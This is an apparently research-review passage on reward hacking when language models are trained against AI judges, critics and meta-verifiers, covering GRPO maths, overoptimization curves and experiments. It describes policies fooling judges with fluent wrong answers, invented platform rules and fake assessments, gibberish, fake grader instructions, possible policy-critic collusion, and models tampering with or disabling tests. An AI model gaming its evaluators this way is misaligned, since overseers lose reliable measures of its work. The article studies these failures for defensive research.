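# Where optimization pressure goes when a policy is trained against layered judges

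## What does it mean to train a policy against layers of judges?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on answers graded by another model instead of a person. The model being trained is the policy, and the model that grades its answers is the judge. The judge's grade becomes the reward, a number that the training algorithm tries to raise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the name to Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, where a model compared pairs of answers against written principles. The method spread partly because it costs less. Lambert estimates that a single preference label costs about a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a model.

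Developers now often put several models between an answer and its reward. A few judges may score the same answer, a critic may argue against it before the judge decides, or another model may check the judge's reasoning. The term "layered judges" covers all of these arrangements. In each, training pushes the policy toward answers that score well. These include some bad answers as well as good ones, so it is not obvious in advance which kind the policy will end up writing.

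A judge can give a high reward to a wrong answer. One school mathematics problem asks for the total number of pictures drawn if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The answer is 41. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, prints a solution that a small policy wrote partway through training. In full sentences, it correctly works out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28 and sets up the sum 5 + 8 + 28, but it gives the total as 31. The judge, a model nearly five times as large, saw the problem and the solution but no answer key, and was asked, "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No", rescaled to between 0 and 1. This solution got 0.82, enough to count as accepted.

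Wang knows that the judge erred because the problem has a known answer. Such a trusted measure is called a gold label, and researchers hide it from the policy and use it only to check on training. A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and the judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. This rate depends on which wrong answers the policy writes. A judge may reject nearly all garbled wrong solutions but accept most fluent ones, so the rate can rise as the policy learns to write more fluently, even though the judge has not changed.

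### From a verdict to a change in the policy

A language model writes by repeatedly sampling a token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so it can produce many different solutions to the same problem. Reinforcement learning samples some of these solutions, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more probable. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than expected. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves the model unchanged.

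Most of the recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes its expectation from the policy's other attempts at the same problem. The policy writes a group of answers, often eight. The judge scores each one, and the algorithm computes

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy attempts the picture problem eight times and the judge gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. The judge accepts two attempts that correctly reach 41 and the fluent solution that ends in 31, and it rejects the other five. The mean reward is 3/8, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.2, and each rejected answer gets about −0.7. The solution ending in 31 therefore gets the same advantage as the two correct ones. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces the faulty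 last sum as much as the sound steps before it.

Suppose that every attempt at a harder problem is wrong, but the judge accepts one. That answer's advantage is about +2.5, twice as large as before. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that in a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/8q), where q is the share of answers the judge accepts. The advantage therefore grows as acceptance becomes rarer. Lambert points out that this can be useful, since a lone correct answer to a hard problem is worth learning from, but a lone wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same advantage. When the judge accepts all the answers in a group, or none, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles this case by collecting samples until enough of them have nonzero advantages.

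Two further parts of the algorithm limit how far the policy moves. Clipping caps the effect of a single update, and an optional KL penalty discourages drift from the starting model. Wang and Lyu and colleagues both left the penalty out, so their policies could drift further than many production recipes would allow.

The word "critic" has two meanings. Older reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with the group's scores (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). In work on overseeing language models, a critic is a model that writes out the flaws in an answer for a judge or the policy to read.

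A judge's mistake becomes a target only if the policy sometimes produces the faulty kind of answer and the judge accepts it. The reward then makes such answers more common, which gives them more chances to earn reward again. Lyu and colleagues note that a pattern gains ground on average whenever the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the other answers in the group. A pattern can therefore spread even if the judge sometimes rejects it, especially on hard problems, where most of the other answers fail.

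This would matter less if judges erred at random, since random errors tend to cancel over thousands of samples. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Biased errors repeat, so a judge that tends to skip the last addition in one tidy solution will probably skip it in the next.

The general name for the result is reward hacking, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines as an agent getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. The paper separates reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the machinery that computes the reward. A solution that ends in 31 and passes is reward gaming. With a language model judge, the usual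 sign is that reward keeps rising while true quality stays flat or falls. Reward hacking doesn't imply that the policy intends to deceive, because the update rule raises the probability of whatever the judge accepted.

### Why anyone adds more judges

When a task has an answer key, there's little reason to use a judge, because a program can compare the final answer with the key and the policy can train on the result. But many tasks have no key, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists summaries of long documents, open-ended research and questions that depend on value judgements as examples. Mathematical proofs also need a judge, because a proof may have no final number to compare, and even when it does, faulty reasoning can reach that number by luck.

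The other reason is that the supervisor may be weaker than the model it supervises. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use a previous-generation model to judge the next one, and they chose a smaller model as judge to imitate this. Human supervisors face the same problem. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) raises the concern that models trained on human ratings of difficult work may learn to produce output that looks good but contains errors the raters systematically miss. A second model that points out the error could make the rater's job much easier. For example, most people can confirm that 5 + 8 + 28 isn't 31 once someone points to that line in a page of algebra, though few would check every line themselves.

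Two proposals from 2018 set out the idea, both with a human as the final judge. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which an agent trained on a narrower task helps a person evaluate the next, more capable agent. They left open whether errors would accumulate from one level to the next. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two agents argue before a human judge. Their scheme relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

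Irving and colleagues also saw that one critic might not be enough, because a criticism can itself be flawed, and so can the reply to it. For example, a critic could object to the correct answer of 41 by falsely claiming that Quincy drew 20 more pictures than Randy, and a careless judge might accept the objection. A spurious critique is an objection that persuades the judge even though the flaw it alleges is absent or trivial.

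### Three arrangements

**Judges in parallel** score the same answer separately, and a fixed rule combines their scores into one reward. In the simplest version, only the policy trains, and the judges' weights stay frozen. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses this layout, training a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO against single judges and against ensembles. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) draws an ensemble's judges from three model families, hoping they won't all make the same mistakes.

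The rule for combining the judges' verdicts can determine whether a wrong answer is reinforced. Suppose three judges read the solution ending in 31 and only one accepts it. If the rule averages their verdicts, the reward is 1/3. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so if the other seven attempts all score zero, this answer gets an advantage of about +2.5, the same as if it had fooled all three judges. If the rule requires unanimity, the answer also scores zero and the group provides no learning signal. However, one overly strict judge can then keep correct answers from being rewarded.

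**A critic before a judge.** The critic's output is evidence for the judge, not a score. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy writes a solution, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge reads both and decides. A single model plays both policy and critic under different instructions and trains in both roles, while the judge stays frozen. The only reward is each side's share of eight sampled verdicts from the judge, so if six favour the solution, its author receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This is debate training, in which one side gains what the other loses. Another design could train a critic with separate weights, or keep the critic frozen and train only the policy.

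**A chain of checks.** In the third arrangement, a meta-judge grades another judge's critique or verdict instead of the original answer. The clearest example is the theorem-proving system in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A generator (the policy) writes proofs, a verifier (a judge that also acts as critic) lists the flaws in each proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a meta-verifier (the meta-judge) checks the verifier's list.

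Shao and colleagues added the third model because of a gap in how they had been training the second. At first the verifier earned reward for matching the score that a human expert had given the proof: 1 minus the distance between the two scores. Nothing in that formula looks at the listed flaws. A verifier could give a bad proof the right score of 0, invent a reason, and collect the full reward. In the picture problem, it could reject the solution ending in 31 on the false ground that Quincy should have 25 pictures. Experts therefore graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, the team trained a meta-verifier on those grades, and the verifier's reward became a product:

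reward of the verifier = correct format × closeness to the expert's score × meta-verifier's grade.

Because the terms are multiplied, the verifier can lose all its reward for a correct score if the meta-verifier catches it inventing a flaw. All three models are trained, but in stages, so each learns from a model trained earlier. The verifier's score for the proof determines 76% of the generator's reward. The other 24% comes from how the generator assesses its own proof. Human experts supply labels for the two upper levels, though an automated procedure took over the labelling of new proofs in the last two rounds of training. The chain can in principle continue upward, and *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes critiques of critiques of critiques.

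### Where the pressure can go

Training can raise the reward in four ways. The intended way is for the policy to get better at the task. It adds 5, 8 and 28 correctly more often, so the judges accept more of its answers.

Optimization pressure can also end up on the weakest judge. The policy then settles on a kind of answer that this judge wrongly accepts, and the combined reward rises even if the other judges remain sound. The weakest judge is the one that is least accurate on the answers the policy actually writes, so a judge with an excellent overall record can be the weakest if it misjudges that kind of answer.

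The third possibility is collusion between the policy and its critics. The critic stops reporting flaws that it could find, or reports harmless ones, and both models keep collecting reward while the answers stay wrong. This requires no agreement or plan, only a pair of habits that earns both models reward. A rule that gives the critic exactly the reward the policy loses removes the joint gain within a single exchange, but in a chain the critic's reward can depend on something quite different from the policy's failure.

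Finally, the policy may learn to write wrong answers that are hard to criticise. The mistake in the solution ending in 31 is easy to see, but a policy could hide the same mistake in a long calculation or leave out the step where it happened. The critic would then find nothing to report, and the judge would accept the answer even though every layer was working as designed.

The reward curve looks much the same in all four cases, so telling them apart takes other measurements. The first is accuracy by the gold label on problems outside the training set. Zhou keeps an exact-match check that the judge never sees. Kenton and colleagues track the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels, and count a falling correlation as reward hacking. Wang uses a "fooled fraction", which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer:

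fooled fraction = (false-positive rate now − false-positive rate at the start) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate at the start).

Such measures can show that the policy is exploiting the judges, but not how. To find that out, researchers need to take the wrong answers that still earn reward and show them to judges whose scores were never used in training and to a new critic that never trained alongside the policy.

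| Where the pressure went | Accuracy by the gold label | Outside judges, on the wrong answers that earn reward | A fresh critic, on the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | Rises | Few such answers remain | Few such answers remain |
| The weakest judge | Flat or falling | Mostly reject them | Finds the flaw |
| Collusion with critics | Flat or falling | Mostly reject them once they see the flaw | Finds the flaw that the training critic left out |
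| Answers that are hard to criticise | Flat or falling | Mostly accept them | Misses the flaw |

Real runs will be less clear-cut than the cases in the table. A policy can improve at the task while also exploiting a judge, so that accuracy rises more slowly than reward. Outside judges may also accept a wrong answer because they learned from similar data to the training judges and share an error with them. Adding more judges of the same kind won't expose that error. Similarly, when a fresh critic finds no flaw, there may still be one that a stronger critic might have found.

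Gold labels have limits too. Lyu and colleagues compared their automatic checker with a blind reading by hand, and the two agreed on 195 of 200 responses. The other five were correct answers that lacked the expected box around the final number, which is a minor problem. A more serious limitation is that a checker of final answers can't detect bad reasoning that arrives at the right number. For proofs or essays, the gold label has to be an expert's opinion. This is largely why the training experiments rely so heavily on mathematics problems with short answers, although layered judges are meant for tasks that have no such answers.

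## What happens when there is only one judge?

With a single judge, reward usually rises until training ends, but true quality stops rising much sooner. The policy's improvement before that point varies across experiments, and in some it doesn't improve at all. Layered judges have to do better than this to be worth using.

### The classic curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard measurement of what happens with a single judge. The judge was a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. Developers normally train a reward model on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. They trained much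 smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy against a proxy's score and used the gold model's score to measure true quality.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, which measures how far the policy has moved. One formula fitted best-of-n, where the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, and another fitted reinforcement learning:

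best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how fast quality improves early on, and β how strongly losses build up later. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, so halving β doubles both the peak quality and how far the policy can move before quality starts to fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

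Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of each gain would be illusory, but true quality would still rise with the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from the policy moving towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. A KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early. More preference data helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original study found no explicit law for its effect.

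The curve also appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods.

The newer experiments mostly replace the reward model with a general language model instructed to grade answers. Many also use mathematics problems with known answers, so the gold label no longer has to come from another model. Some of the resulting curves look like the classic one, while others lack the initial rise in quality.

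### More answers accepted, no more correct

Zhou's main experiment did not show this rise. A 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, then graded them without an answer key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones, trained the model by DPO to prefer the accepted ones, and ran two rounds of this. On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

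Accuracy was low by design. Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning and asked for only a final answer and a short trace, which left more wrong answers for training to work on. The arithmetic shows why this matters:

pass rate − accuracy = (share of answers that are wrong × false-positive rate) − (share that are right × share of right answers rejected).

The gap between pass rate and accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy started between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only about 0.09 to 0.13. In one such run, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were few of them, so the small gap doesn't necessarily mean the judge was much more reliable in that setting. Zhou's main result is best read as showing what happens when a policy gets most problems wrong.

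Zhou checked whether the wrong answers had become more convincing by freezing the original judge and showing it wrong answers from before and after training. The false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.60 to 0.89 for a 14-billion-parameter model, each trained on its own verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter judge, initially the strictest, became the most permissive. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the policy had mainly changed how it got problems wrong. The accepted wrong answers were also shorter on average after training, which rules out padding as the explanation.

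A control run suggests that training on the judge's reward widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy. With that reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. Zhou kept the algorithm and data the same in the control but rewarded answers that exactly matched the key. Accuracy then rose by 0.03, and the gap changed by less than 0.01.

The convincing errors also worked on judges that had played no part in training. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers to larger Qwen models and to models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families:

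| Judge | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |

The Llama judge began to reject more of the correct answers, even though it looks the most robust. The difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 0.270 to 0.082, which made its verdicts nearly useless for telling the two apart.

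The judges were able to do the mathematics. Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of these problems when it saw only the question. When Zhou made it commit to its own answer before comparing that with the policy's, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers. Without this step, it had been accepting plausible solutions without working out whether they were right.

Selection can produce the same effect without training. Zhou had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and pick the one it judged best. The model's acceptance rate exceeded the share of programs that passed hidden tests by 0.20 for a single program and by 0.588 for the one picked from 16. The share that passed rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

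But hacking didn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a Gemma policy, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Why some policies improve first

A policy can learn a great deal from a single judge that has no answer key. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K with itself as the judge. They asked it "Is the answer correct?" and based the reward on the probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run trained on the answer key. When they continued training far past that point, accuracy collapsed while reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and state that no other answer was logically possible.

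This is the classic curve, whereas Zhou found a flat line with the same model family and problem set. The most likely explanation is that the two policies differed in how much unused ability training could draw out. Rentschler and Roberts started from a base model, which hasn't had the usual training to follow instructions, and let it write full solutions. It could do far better than its starting score suggested. Zhou's policy had little room to improve in its restricted format, since even rewards from the answer key added only 0.03. The experiments also differ in training method and length, so this explanation is a guess.

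Wang tested part of the explanation directly by training Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight frozen judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings. Each run used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps. Averaged over repeated runs, no pairing gained more than 0.04 in accuracy on 200 held-out problems at any checkpoint. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy stayed roughly flat. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 by step 150, while the judge began accepting nearly everything the policy wrote.

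Wang then replaced the judge with the answer key and kept the rest of the recipe. The larger policy gained 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096, so the judge's reward had prevented a measurable gain for this policy. The smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.059. Its flat accuracy can't be attributed entirely to the judges, because it might not have improved much in so short a run under any reward.

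Accuracy on the training samples rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings, so a developer watching these runs could easily have thought that the policies were learning. Wang checked four of these pairings by comparing randomly sampled answers with greedy ones, which the model writes by always choosing its most probable next token. For the larger policy under a 3-billion-parameter judge, sampled accuracy rose by 0.23 over the first 50 steps, but greedy accuracy rose by only 0.035, too little to distinguish from zero. The policy was mostly becoming more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. Wang calls this sampling sharpening, and it also happened early in training with the answer key.

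Judges can fail even when they have the right answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge was given the correct answers to GSM8K problems and scored solutions from 1 to 5. Without the paper's proposed safeguard, the judge's scores rose sharply, but test accuracy peaked early. The single-judge baseline of Kenton and colleagues, whose judge had no answer key, also improved before it declined.

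### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy?

If every judge has exploitable errors, it would help to know which judges take longest to exploit. Wang sets out two possible explanations: the gap account, in which this depends on how capable the judge is compared with the policy, and the judge account, in which it depends on the judge's own skill, regardless of the policy.

Kenton and colleagues support the gap account, writing that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They also found that a policy hacked a weakened judge faster. But weakening the judge while keeping the same policy both lowers the judge's skill and widens the gap, so this result fits the skill account as well as the gap account. Separating the two requires comparing judges of different skill that have similar leads over their policies.

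Wang measured a judge's skill before training by its AUC, the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The depth of hacking was the fooled fraction averaged over steps 101 to 150. Judges with a higher AUC tended to be less deeply fooled, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges were also fooled less than smaller ones from the same family. Against the smaller policy, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters reached fooled fractions of 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37. Size was a poor predictor across families, where a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters reached 0.67 and an OLMo judge with 7 billion reached 0.85.

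Before running the relevant experiments, Wang also picked out two comparisons between pairings. The gap account predicts that a judge with a larger lead over its policy should hold out at least as long. The lead here is the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, after converting both to log odds:

| Comparison | Policy and judge (parameters) | Judge's lead | Steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Fooled fraction late in training |
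|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion, 3 billion | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5 billion, 7 billion | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 billion, 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5 billion, 3 billion | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and more completely. This supports the judge account, but Wang doesn't treat it as settled.

The study can't reliably separate the accounts because it has only two policies and 12 pairings. Among judges facing the same policy, lead and AUC give the same ranking because the policy's accuracy is the same for all of them, so only differences between the two policies can separate the accounts. Depth had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the lead, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.95 to 0.00. The evidence on how soon hacking began was even weaker. The 12 pairings also share judges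 and policies, so they are not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest.

The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than their policies, the case the gap account was meant to explain. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It solved 58.5% of the held-out problems and the policy solved 61%, so the two were about equally capable. The policy fooled this judge no earlier than it fooled a larger Qwen2.5 judge with a similar AUC, and it fooled both almost completely. But it fooled the small judge sooner and more completely than a Llama judge with nearly the same AUC, which is hard to explain on the judge account. AUC leaves out something that differs between model families.

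In an older study, Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with only 12 million. If a larger gap between policy and judge made hacking worse, the larger policy should have exploited the reward model more. Instead, true quality peaked after almost the same amount of movement from the starting policy in both cases, and the final difference between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence against the gap account, but the study compared only two policy sizes, and a trained reward model may behave differently from a language model with grading instructions.

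Zhou's results count against the judge account. Each policy was judged by a copy of itself, so the difference in capability stayed small as both grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters. If the judge account were right, the larger judges should have resisted better, but all three ended up with false-positive rates around 0.9. However, Zhou didn't design the experiment to test this, and a larger model isn't always a better judge. Overall, the judge account has somewhat better support where the judge is at least as capable as the policy, and the question is still open for weaker judges.

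### Judges that reason before they score

A more careful judge is an obvious remedy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that score immediately with judges that first write out their reasoning. The policies had to follow general instructions, including requests for essays and creative writing, so there was no answer key. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger model as the gold standard, in this case gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9.

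The training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score (distillation), then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The team trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge grade their responses to new prompts.

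Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge first rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it, and neither did grading criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt.

These judges had looked reliable beforehand. On ordinary answers, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge was 87.8, where 100 is perfect. With the grading criteria it reached 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge. A plausible explanation is that a judge that answers immediately learns which features usually go with a high score. That works on ordinary answers, but training pushes the policy towards unusual answers that have those features without the quality. Liu and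 colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they did find that more reasoning helped. Policies hacked a judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that wrote about 200, and the judge that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results.

When the team read the answers of a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had learned to fool both the reasoning judge it was trained against and the gold judge. Training against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters had seemed to solve the problem, because the gold judge also gave the policies higher and higher scores, with a sharp rise after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

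The policy refused a request for a harmless essay. Its response cited a platform rule against the request, included made-up text for that rule, and inserted a marker suggesting that the answer had ended. It then added what looked like a separate assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the response a 9. The team read more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this strategy didn't stop it from working.

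The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where a judge, in this case a different OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. This second policy used similar tricks, including inventing requirements that its own answer met.

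Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might break down once policies could manipulate the judge, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. The Llama policy's text does manipulate its judges. Its success also undermines the use of a stronger model as a gold label, because the policy had improved enormously by that measure even though its essays had become obviously worse.

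Distillation seems to have helped the tricks carry over to the gold judge. The team trained another 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge without showing it the gold judge's reasoning. Its agreement score was 86.0, almost the same as the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge's 85.9. Yet policies trained against it fooled only their training judge, and their scores from the gold judge fell. Perhaps the distilled judges had copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same tricks worked on both. That can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 supplied none of the reasoning and was also fooled.

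Two judges with nearly identical agreement scores therefore led to opposite results. An agreement score is an average over ordinary answers, so it doesn't measure how often a policy will write the answers that the judge gets wrong. This is why Lyu and colleagues predict hacking from exposure, which combines the judge's errors with what the policy tends to write.

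## Which flaw in a judge does training exploit first?

Training tends to first exploit the flaw that earns the most reward at the start of the run. This may not be the judge's worst flaw, because the policy may rarely write the kind of answer that the judge gets wrong most often.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a case that is hard to explain from the judge's errors alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. A program compared each answer with the correct one, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rechecked the answers that the program rejected. An off-the-shelf judge stayed reliable throughout training, even though simple tricks often fooled it in separate tests. The team then fine-tuned this judge, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. After about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned judge, the policy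 began to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish, and the judge accepted these answers. Yet the two versions had performed similarly in the separate tests, accepting answers made only of symbols 24% of the time before fine-tuning and 30% after.

### Exposure

To predict which flaw a policy will exploit first, Lyu and colleagues calculate each flaw's exposure:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

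Propensity is how often the starting policy writes a given kind of bad answer, and the false-positive rate here covers only answers of that kind. Each training step in these experiments has 256 answers, so multiplying exposure by 256 gives the expected number of rewards per step at the start of training. All exposure figures below are in rewards per step.

In one run, the policy exploited claims of special authority first, although the judge accepted claims of a missing proof at a higher rate. The starting policy claimed special authority for its answer, without showing any work, in 2.1% of its responses. The judge accepted 61% of these, which earned about 3.3 rewards per step. Only 0.6% of the starting policy's responses said that a proof existed without giving one. The judge accepted 90% of these, but they earned only about 1.4 rewards per step.

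### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. Each judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. The six judges that the team measured were 93% to 99% accurate on ordinary answers. The team tested 14 patterns of bad answer, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). All were empty or formulaic, such as stray symbols, an opening phrase with no solution after it, a bare claim of correctness, or a fake instruction to the grader.

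The policy almost never wrote such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fitted any of the patterns, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given out less than 0.03 rewards per step. The team therefore trained the policy to write them more often, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples. The team rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared once at each dose, which kept a pattern's dose independent of how easily it fooled the judges.

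Before training, the team measured propensity on 4,000 samples from each starting policy for each set of problems, measured false-positive rates on 471 problems, and recorded the exposures. They then did 36 main runs of 300 GRPO steps, including three control runs without planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that followed it, were wrong, and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

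The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. Because the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, the team added six runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted that the policy would exploit one pattern first, while either the false-positive rate or the propensity predicted the other.

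| Basis for the prediction | First exploited pattern predicted, 12 main runs | First exploited pattern predicted, 6 two-pattern runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. The 12 runs aren't independent, because they shared only three starting policies. However, the six two-pattern runs each had their own starting policy, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern for all nine starting policies.

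The false-positive rate alone still predicted well which patterns the policy would exploit at all, with an AUC of 0.937. Exposure had an AUC of 0.974, meaning that an exploited pattern had a higher exposure score than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

Exposure also helps explain what Huang and colleagues saw. Lyu and colleagues measured the same two judges' false-positive rates on the exact strings they had planted, because the rate for one string can differ from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points. The fine-tuned judge accepted one lone symbol on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. With the same starting policies and hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

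*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that propensity matters. It gave models arithmetic puzzles in a coding environment where they could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. The models were fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. Several models that had not previously cheated under reinforcement learning then learned to do so within 100 steps. With the size of the dataset fixed, a higher share of cheating examples led to earlier cheating. Lyu and colleagues found an effect of dose in the same direction, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The examples in *Countdown-Code* may also have influenced how models cheated. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen them disabled the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat without them changed the puzzle's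 target number.

### How long the first exploit takes

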